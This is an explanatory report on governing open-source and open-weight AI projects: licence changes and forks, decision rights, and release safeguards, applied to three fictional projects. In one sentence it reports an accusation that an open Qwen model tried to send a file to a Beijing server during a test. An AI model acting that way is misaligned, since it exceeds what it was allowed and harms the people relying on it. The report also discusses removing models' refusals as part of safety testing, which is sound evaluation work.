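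These safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. Adapting a model to Thai involves changing its weights, as does training it to ignore its safety rules, so a method that blocks the harmful training may also make the Thai adaptation harder. Some methods also reduce the model's general ability. A developer that wants others to build on its model should ask a few trusted outsiders to adapt a protected version before releasing it.

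If an equally capable model without such protection is free to download, attackers will use that one, while everyone who adapts the protected model still has to deal with the protection's drawbacks.

### Comparing the measures

A developer with little time should start by modifying a copy of its own model as an attacker would. This shows whether the model is dangerous enough to need the other measures while the developer can still act on the result. If the danger is specialised knowledge, filtering the training data from the start of pre-training is the most durable option, but the developer must decide to do it long before release. If the danger is hacking, delaying release so that maintainers can repair software is likely to achieve more than a licence.

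| Measure | Speed | Safety | Control | Contribution | Does it still work after download? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-use licence | Little delay for the developer, but legal checks for users | Deters careless companies, not criminals | Gives the developer grounds to demand removal or sue | Puts off some companies | Only against people the developer can find |
| User or revenue threshold | Large companies must negotiate | Little effect on misuse | Gives the developer power over large companies | Puts off the largest firms and can cost the EU exemption | Only against large, visible companies |
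| Staged release | Adds days to months | Gives time for testing and repairs | Lets the developer cancel until the last stage | Most outside work starts later | No, but repairs made during the delay last |
| Trained refusals | Adds some post-training | Stop casual misuse | Set the default behaviour | Few obstacles to adaptation | Until someone removes them |
| Filters and monitoring on the developer's service | Can change at any time | Catch some misuse and allow bans | Strong on that service | May block legitimate security work | No |
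| Removing dangerous data | Under 1% more computing in *Deep Ignorance*, but needs early planning | Good for specialised knowledge, weaker for hacking | Limits what every copy has learned | Less useful to defenders and researchers in that field | Partly, until someone supplies or retrains the knowledge |
| Modification-resistant safeguards | Add training and testing | May raise an attacker's costs | Make some changes harder | Can obstruct legitimate adaptation | Partly, and not yet reliably |

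## Changing the governance model later

A developer can open a project further at almost any time, for example by sharing decision rights. It can also make the project more closed by keeping its next model private, but it can't take back what people have already downloaded.

| Choice | Can the organisation reverse it? | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping decision rights | Yes, by sharing them later | The contributions it missed by waiting |
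| Withholding weights | Yes, by publishing them later | The contributions it missed by waiting |
| Publishing software under an open licence | Only for later versions | Everyone's right to use and fork the versions already out |
| Publishing weights | Only for later models | The copies people have downloaded |
| Giving a project's name to a foundation | Seldom, and only if the foundation agrees | The loss of the name; the company can fork the code but must call it something else |

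### When waiting pays

Suppose a company expects to gain 10 by donating its library to a foundation if other firms then invest in it, and to lose 6 if they don't. It thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Donating now is worth 2 on average (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6). If the company could find out within a year whether other firms would invest, it would donate only if they would, so waiting would be worth 5 (0.5 × 10). The delay may drive some partners to a rival library, which would reduce the gain of 10, but waiting is still better unless that figure falls below 4.

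This assumes that the company learns something by waiting, but it may not if outsiders are holding back because of its control. Chip makers doubled their participation in PyTorch after Meta gave up sole control, and Meta would have learned little about their response from another year of sole control. Waiting is more useful when the company can settle the uncertainty by itself, for example by testing whether a model is dangerous.

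If a company keeps the option of closing its project, contributors take the risk that it will. Some of them will want a commitment to keep it open before they start work.

### How a company changes a licence

HashiCorp makes Terraform, a tool that lets companies describe the servers and networks they need in code. On 10 August 2023 it moved its products from an open-source licence, the Mozilla Public License, to the more restrictive Business Source License. The change took four steps:

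1. HashiCorp already had the necessary rights. The Mozilla licence requires people who distribute modified files to keep them under the same terms, but every contributor had signed an agreement that let HashiCorp license their work as it liked, as Edge (2023) explains in *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF*.
2. The company announced new terms for later versions. People could still copy, modify and use the code, except in products that competed with HashiCorp's. Each version returns to the Mozilla licence after four years.
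3. Competitors could keep the old versions but lost access to later features, bug fixes and security patches.
4. Users had to decide whether to accept the terms, move to another tool or continue from the last open version.

Redis, the company behind the database of the same name, had an easier first step because the database's BSD licence already let anyone reuse the code in a product with different licence terms.

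HashiCorp said it spent tens of millions of dollars a year developing its open-source products, while other vendors sold them without contributing much in return. That is a real grievance, but changing the licence may not be a good remedy. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) cites an analysis of several companies that changed their licences, which found no evidence that the change had affected their financial results.

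Terraform's users objected that nobody could be sure what HashiCorp would count as competing, now or later. Within two weeks, nearly 100 companies had signed a manifesto asking it to reverse the change. HashiCorp didn't, and on 25 August the group announced a fork, now called OpenTofu, which the Linux Foundation hosts.

### Who left, and who joined the forks

Redis changed its licence on 20 March 2024, and eight days later a group of its outside contributors started a fork called Valkey, also at the Linux Foundation. Foster compared both cases with Elasticsearch, a search engine that Amazon forked as OpenSearch after its owner, Elastic, changed the licence in 2021.

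| Original project | Regular outside contributors before | Regular outside contributors after | Contributors to the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 3 | 2 | OpenSearch: 9, of whom 7 worked at Amazon |
| Terraform | 2 | 2 | OpenTofu: 31, from 11 organisations |
| Redis | 12 | 0 | Valkey: 29, from 10 companies |

Regular contributors are those who made at least five commits, or at least ten for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch. The figures for OpenTofu and Valkey cover people at organisations that made at least five commits. Each period is a year, except for Valkey and for Redis after the change, where Foster had only six months of data.

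Elastic and HashiCorp lost few outside contributors because they had few. Outsiders had made more than half of the regular contributors' commits to Redis, and 18 of them went on to work on its fork, Valkey. None of the contributors to OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform, had worked on Terraform before, and one company, Spacelift, wrote over half of the lines added to OpenTofu in its first year. A fork can therefore start without any of the original developers if companies pay engineers to learn the code.

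*Community Erosion Post License Change* (Visser, 2025) reports a smaller loss at Redis, where 9 of 24 recent contributors made no commits in the year after the fork. Visser counted anyone with a single commit, including Redis employees, who mostly did more work after the change. Valkey grew from 18 contributors to 49 in 18 months, and in 2025 it received about 80 pull requests a month, compared with 42 for Redis. Visser's employer, Percona, sells support for Valkey, but the figures come from public records.

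For decades the original project was nearly always the safer choice after a fork, according to RedMonk. Valkey, a fork of Redis, looks like an exception. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that it had slightly more commits than Redis in almost every month, without the decline that most forks suffer. Amazon supplied 30 of its contributors, far more than any other company, so Valkey would be in trouble if Amazon stopped contributing.

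Adoption is harder to measure. AWS's *Valkey turns two* reports over 100 million downloads of Valkey's packaged version, 17 times the figure a year earlier. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users is certainly much smaller. AWS also sells a Valkey service, so it has an interest in reporting growth. TechTarget describes a consulting firm, Masterpoint, that began moving most of its clients from Terraform to OpenTofu, but this is only one case.

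Redis returned to open source on 1 May 2025 by adding the AGPL, a licence that requires anyone offering a modified version over a network to publish the changes. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, its chief executive, Trollope (2025), wrote that the 2024 licence change had "achieved our goal" because AWS and Google now maintained their own fork, but admitted that it "hurt our relationship with the Redis community".

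Redis's return to an open licence didn't reunite it with Valkey. Redis can use Valkey's code, but Valkey can't use the new Redis code without giving up its more permissive terms, as Techzine's *Valkey the open source Redis fork built for true community governance* explains. Valkey's contributors also had little reason to return to a project that one company still controlled.

### Why a model is harder to fork

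The possibility of a fork restrains a company even if nobody forks the project. Osborne and colleagues cite research finding that this possibility encourages dominant contributors to keep the others happy. This restraint is weaker for an AI model because outsiders who copy the weights don't get the means to train a successor.

In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which activates 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters for each token. Suppose outsiders wanted to train a model like it from scratch, using 36 trillion tokens of text, as much as Alibaba used for its older Qwen3 models. By the European Commission's formula, this takes

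6 × 95 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ calculations.

A processor performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need about 14 million hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $28 million, excluding wages, failed experiments and post-training. A few large companies could afford that together, but a group of volunteers couldn't. They would also need to collect the data and write the training code, since Alibaba's weights contain neither.

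Training the published weights further is cheaper, but outsiders can't get every later improvement that way. PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) reports that Alibaba redesigned three parts of the architecture for its next flagship, Qwen4-Max. In Alibaba's own test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67. People with only the old weights would have to work out the new design and repeat much of the training.

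A fully open model such as Ai2's OLMo is easier to keep developing because its data and training code are public, but someone still has to pay for the processors.

### Alibaba and Meta change course

Qwen3.8-Max is so far the only one of Alibaba's Max models with public weights. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 only through its own apps and paid service, and said that smaller models in the series would be available soon, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

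PyTorchKR notes that the launch announcement doesn't mention publishing the Max weights, so it gives no reason for withholding them. Alibaba may want to sell access to its best model and use the smaller ones to attract developers, or it may have safety concerns. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba removed data meant to improve the model's attack skills, and that in October the AI company Cohere had accused an open Qwen model of trying to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. But neither fact shows why Alibaba withheld the weights.

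Meta seemed to be moving the other way in August. On the 10th it released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a personal computer, under a permissive licence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that people would be worse off if a few companies or governments controlled advanced AI (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). He also wanted lower US barriers to open models, to compete better with Chinese companies, and Meta planned more open-weight releases soon (Reuters, 2026, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*).

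About three weeks later, Meta released a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.3, but would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In August, Zuckerberg had said that Meta would give developers a way to use Muse Spark 1.2, according to Chan, but developers couldn't tell from that plan whether they would be able to download 1.3.

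Both companies decide again with each release. Anyone who built on Qwen3.8-Max can keep running it, but has no claim on its successor.

### From one founder to shared rule

Founders sometimes give up control because of burnout. This was the main reason Guido van Rossum gave up the final say over Python in 2018, according to The Turing Way's *Ethical Considerations when Choosing an Open Source Governance Model*. Python's developers then had to choose a new governance model without him, and they collected proposals through their existing process for changing the language.

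For *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025, revised February 2026), Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues collected the first and latest versions, up to 2022, of the written rules of 637 GitHub projects. They used software to extract who could or had to do what.

On average, the kinds of role covered by a project's rules rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and the kinds of action from 3.86 to 4.46. Less than half of each increase remained after the researchers adjusted for the greater length of later documents. Rules about the project's leader took up about the same small share throughout. Noori and colleagues conclude that projects add committees and duties around their existing leaders instead of replacing those leaders, and that the first set of rules tends to last.

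The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Only 279 of the 637 projects had versions of their governance documents from different days, and the main comparisons use those 279. The study also examined the documents rather than what people did. A project can publish rules while its founder still decides everything, and a rule may have stayed unchanged because it worked or because everyone ignored it.

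Sharing power doesn't guarantee success. Noori and colleagues cite research in which the most successful online game communities gave their administrators more power. A founder can reasonably keep the final say while a project is small, but should write down how the project would choose a successor. Otherwise, contributors may have to agree on a procedure just after losing the person who settled their disagreements.

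### Which promises are hard to break

| Commitment | Who can break it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The company alone | Redis promised in 2018 to keep its BSD licence and dropped it in 2024 |
| Licence already granted | Nobody, for the versions it covers | OpenTofu started from the last open version of Terraform |
| Copyright spread among contributors | Only the contributors together | Linux has tens of thousands of copyright holders and no agreement that lets one body relicense their work |
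| Trademark held by a foundation | The foundation | The Linux Foundation owns OpenTofu's name, according to Scalr's *How OpenTofu's Community-First Approach is Reshaping Infrastructure as Code* |
| Charter that requires several parties' consent | Those parties together | The Model Context Protocol needs two-thirds of its core maintainers and its Linux Foundation entity to approve a change to its rules |

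HashiCorp's contributor agreement shows that a statement can be weak even in a legal document. Its introduction used to state that the agreement would keep the company's projects under free and open-source licences. The new version refers to "source code-available licenses" instead. The binding terms stayed the same, because they had never limited HashiCorp's choice of licence. Edge adds that a new owner could abandon a company's promises. By 2024, IBM was buying HashiCorp.

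Edge thinks a charity such as the Python Software Foundation probably couldn't adopt a closed licence, because its charter commits it to the public benefit. The Linux Foundation is a trade association, which serves an industry, so Edge considers such a change slightly easier there, though still unlikely. If a foundation owns a project's trademark, a departing company can't take the name, but that ownership doesn't by itself prevent a licence change.

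A rule that requires several parties to agree offers less protection when those parties are not independent. Anthropic's two lead maintainers can remove the Model Context Protocol's core maintainers, so the consent of the Linux Foundation's entity is harder to bypass than theirs.

None of these commitments obliges a developer to publish its next model. The developer could promise this in a contract with its partners, but an unconditional promise would be unwise because tests might later show that the model was dangerous. A better promise would cover the software and weights already published, and specify which test results would lead the developer to withhold the next model. Partners would then know the main risk before they invested, and the developer would still be free to act on the test results.

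## Three example projects and the choices that suit them

A company can govern each of its projects differently. Halden, a fictional AI company, is planning three projects, which are also invented, as are their figures.

- **Switchboard** is a protocol that lets AI agents operate business software, such as payroll systems.
- **Marula** is a small language model for eight southern African languages that have little text online.
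- **Kestrel** is one of the most capable models in the world and is especially good at hacking.

### The questions, in order

Halden asks the same questions about each project:

1. What are its separate parts?
2. Whose work or money does it need, and what might put those people off?
3. How quickly does someone have to decide things?
4. What flaws could outsiders find, and would a fix reach the people at risk?
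5. What would publishing each part add to the harm people can already do?

Halden chooses the decision rights, contribution rules, licence and release schedule only after answering these questions. It identifies the parts first because the other answers can differ between parts. The answer about harm can rule out publishing a part, even if publication otherwise looks attractive.

| | Switchboard | Marula | Kestrel |
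|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Specification, software kits, tests, name | Texts, voice recordings, training code, weights, tests | Weights, paid service, evaluation tools, records of test attacks |
| Investors and their fears | Large software companies fear changes that favour Halden | Speakers fear losing control of their recordings | Security teams fear losing access |
| Speed needed | Days for a security fix, months for an incompatible change | Days to accept data, months to plan training | Hours to stop an attack, weeks to decide on publication |
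| Flaws and fixes | Design flaws; a fix may require every product to change | Wrong or offensive wording; phones without a connection update late | Ways round the safeguards; Halden can fix them for everyone while the weights are private |
| Added harm | Very little | Some fraud, in languages that other models write badly | Far better attacks than any public model can build |

### Switchboard: a foundation with a limit on each employer

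The best argument for keeping Switchboard in-house is that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) did well under Anthropic's control. It had more than 10,000 active public servers when the company gave it away, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). Halden's engineers also know Switchboard's design best and can settle most arguments in an afternoon. If competitors could vote down a redesign, Halden would have less reason to pay for one.

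The case for a foundation depends on how much other companies have to invest. A small web service can support Switchboard with a week's work, but three large payroll companies would each need about a year to rebuild their payment-approval checks. Suppose the rebuild costs one of them 6 units and brings in 10, unless a later change to the protocol makes the work useless. The company puts that risk at 50% if Halden decides alone and 25% if others share the decisions. Sharing decisions therefore turns its expected loss of 1 into an expected gain of 1.5. Few businesses would want Switchboard without those three companies, so Halden chooses the foundation.

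The foundation owns the name and holds the money, but companies can't buy seats among the maintainers. Maintainers serve as individuals, a rule that Model Context Protocol adopted partly to stop any one organisation from taking control of the project. That rule isn't enough by itself, because both of MCP's lead maintainers work at Anthropic. Switchboard therefore allows no employer more than two of its five maintainers, so Halden always needs at least one outsider's vote to get its way.

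Anyone can propose a change. Contributors keep their copyright, as they do under Model Context Protocol's rules, and the project publishes everything under the Apache 2.0 licence. It releases incompatible changes every six months, after a public trial. Security fixes can't wait that long, so any two maintainers with different employers can publish one immediately and explain it afterwards.

Misuse hardly affects the choice. Axios reported in August 2026 that researchers at Dream had found attackers using open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but people who can run an operation like that can also write their own connections to tools.

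Halden would keep control if the three payroll companies started building support for Switchboard without being given a vote. It should pay more attention to what they do than to what they say in negotiations, since a company that wants influence has a reason to exaggerate its fears.

### Marula: volunteers who control the data

Marula's data is its most sensitive part. In some of the recordings, elderly people tell family stories that mention illnesses and old disputes. Halden can't recall recordings or weights once they are published, and a speaker who regrets taking part can't change their voice to avoid being recognized.

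Licensing the parts separately therefore makes sense. The AI Alliance, which supports open AI projects, uses Apache 2.0 for code and model weights, CDLA Permissive 2.0 for data and CC BY 4.0 for documentation. It also warns that data on the public internet rarely comes with a licence. Halden uses these licences for the code, the weights, the documentation and any texts whose authors have agreed. The recordings stay in an archive that the speakers control. Halden trains on transcripts with the names removed, because models sometimes repeat passages from their training data.

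Halden could pay a university to run the project. It needs 5,000 checked sentences in each of the eight languages, with two people checking each one, which makes 80,000 judgements. At 40 judgements an hour, the work would take 2,000 hours and cost $30,000 at $15 an hour. Paid staff work to a deadline and keep working during exams. Halden would also avoid asking speakers in poor regions to work for nothing on a product that may earn it money.

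Halden should choose volunteers for their knowledge of local speech, not to save money. The university's staff mostly speak the standard form of each language and may not notice when a phrase is rude or meaningless in a village 300 kilometres away. Volunteers who help choose the topics and spellings also have a reason to keep correcting the tests after Halden has moved on to another model. Halden therefore chooses a volunteer community and pays people for the dullest checking.

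An elected council of speakers decides which data to accept and what to publish. Halden decides when to train, because it pays for the processors. The council elects two coordinators for each language because, as The Turing Way points out, a project with a single leader has no formal way to intervene if that person disappears or stops sharing the community's values. Any fluent speaker can contribute, and a second speaker reviews each contribution.

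The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, though this depends on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. Marula is useless for hacking, but it could help fraudsters whose messages in these languages are full of mistakes. Halden should therefore compare Marula with the other tools available in each language, because a comparison with the best English-language models would miss this risk.

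*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar check by the AI company Thinking Machines before it released its Inkling models. Four outside organisations tested the models, and the company also trained versions to comply with harmful requests. It found that the models were no more dangerous than existing open ones, but called such a finding "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether easy customisation, or the ability to handle images and sound, would make harm easier. One of its tests paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones in 17 languages. Marula's volunteers can write such pairs for their own languages.

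Halden publishes the tests first and releases the weights once speakers of all eight languages are satisfied with the results. Each version comes with a list of known errors, because someone using an offline copy may not get the next version for months.

The choice depends on how many volunteers contribute regularly. Halden runs a three-month trial and will hire the university for any language with fewer than ten regular contributors. The other languages can stay with their volunteers.

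### Kestrel: closed weights and public evaluation tools

Before deciding, Halden tested a copy of Kestrel with its refusals removed. The copy built working attacks in 30 of 50 tests, while the best model anyone can download did so in 12.

There is still a serious argument for publishing the weights. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including the US and UK, to mean that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking AI to well-meaning people, and he agrees. If that is right, withholding Kestrel mainly deprives volunteer maintainers and small hospitals of a defensive tool, while criminals need only wait a few months for something similar. A published copy would also keep working if a government ordered Halden to suspend its service.

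That argument works only if the dangerous ability is already public or soon will be, and whether it is can depend on which ability one measures. In *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports that its own open model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 at finding known flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but far lower at building attacks (54.4% to 78%). Someone who looked only at the scores for finding flaws could wrongly conclude that publishing a model like Fable 5 would add no new dangerous ability.

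Keeping the weights private lets Halden retain its power to stop misuse. It also gives maintainers time to repair software, probably four to seven months, which is how far open models have recently trailed closed ones. But Partnership on AI warns that weights can leak even when only a few people have access. A theft would end Halden's control as completely as publication would, and defenders would get no notice. Halden therefore has to budget for strong security if it wants the benefits of keeping the weights private.

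Halden could also let outsiders retrain Kestrel on its own servers. Thinking Machines argues that this provides most of the benefits of openness while still letting the provider monitor users and cut them off. The company sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but it admits that retraining gives people more scope for misuse than ordinary access does.

Halden keeps the weights closed and offers retraining only to defenders it has vetted. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A rule like that could exclude a volunteer who maintains an important library alone, so Halden also accepts an individual's record of work on a public project.

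One engineer on duty can suspend an account or switch off Kestrel's hacking functions. The chief executive, the head of security and an outside director must all agree before the weights are published. Stopping should be much easier than publishing, because customers lose only a few hours if a suspension is mistaken, but publication is permanent.

Halden does publish Kestrel's evaluation tools, under Apache 2.0, and accepts new tests from anyone. *MobileCybench* (2026), which measures how well AI agents find and exploit flaws in mobile apps, is a good guide to what such a release should include. Its developers published the software that runs the tests, 13 app environments, 495 automatic probes, and paired faulty and repaired versions for five flaws that were already public. Because they had found 23 previously unreported flaws during the project, they withheld the agents' working attacks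 and run records, and they will add the remaining pairs as fixes come out.

Halden also keeps some of its own tests private so that nobody can train a model on the answers. If other companies start using its tools, Halden could hand the tools to an independent body. Anthropic did this with Petri, a tool for testing models' behaviour, which it gave to the non-profit Meridian Labs so that people across the industry would see the results as neutral.

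Halden would reverse this choice if an equally capable model were already public, so every three months it removes the refusals from the best open model and gives it the same tests as Kestrel. If the two are equally good at building attacks, withholding Kestrel no longer protects many people, and Halden would publish it unless Kestrel were more dangerous in some other way, such as helping with biological weapons.

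### Why adding up scores misleads

Halden's managers first tried to decide about Kestrel by giving each option up to ten points for each of the four considerations.

| Option | Speed | Safety | Control | Contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 9 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 23 |
| Keep the weights closed and publish the tools | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 22 |

Publishing scores one point higher, mostly because a ten-point scale can't show how bad the worst outcome is. Suppose publication would bring $50 million in benefits but carry a 2% chance of attacks costing $10 billion. The expected loss is $200 million, four times the benefit. In the table, that risk counts as a four-point disadvantage on safety, which the seven-point advantage on contribution outweighs.

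The total also ignores the fact that Halden can reverse a decision to withhold the weights but not a decision to publish them.

The managers could try to fix the method by giving safety more weight. If they multiplied the safety scores by five, keeping Kestrel closed would win by 50 to 35. But with the same weight, they might decide not to publish Marula, whose worst likely result is more convincing fraud. To choose a suitable weight for each project, they would have to estimate how severe and how likely the worst outcome was, and the scores would add very little to those estimates.

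A better method is to set a limit on the risk of severe, irreversible harm, drop any option that exceeds it, and compare the rest on their other merits. The limit can't be zero, because almost any publication has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. Halden should write the limit down before the test results arrive, while nobody is yet defending a launch date.

### What the published guides leave out

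*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses limits in much the same way. It sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a model in the green zone, must restrict or stage the release of one in the yellow zone, and suspends the release of one in the red zone. To count as green, a model has to be acceptably safe even after someone has modified it maliciously. The test should be this demanding because one expert team can strip out the safeguards and republish the result for people with no expertise.

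The framework also shows a weakness in Halden's plan for Kestrel. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases. If each new model is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the best public one, ten rounds of releases could raise the danger by 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), even though each release looks harmless. Halden should therefore also compare Kestrel with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of a year earlier.

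Two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues want stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones, but they leave the exact level to an overall judgement of the model, its likely users and society's defences. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, which uses the company's own release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, so an outside body should check any developer's classification.

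Partnership on AI lists 15 safety measures and who should carry them out, including the companies that host or adapt a model. It also suggests publishing some components without the weights, as Halden does with its evaluation tools. But it found no agreed thresholds for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to start with a closed or restricted release and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a "sufficient time period".

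These guides would help Halden with Kestrel but offer little for Switchboard. They concentrate on what a release might do to the public, and don't cover whether a partner will invest without a vote or how long a project can wait for a decision. The AI Alliance requires projects to disclose who leads them, how they make decisions and where their code, data and funding come from. It can also approve a different licence if someone raises a safety concern, but it offers no test of whether a release is dangerous. Halden needs both kinds of guide because its projects are so varied.

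Each of these is useful only to a developer that tests its models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.
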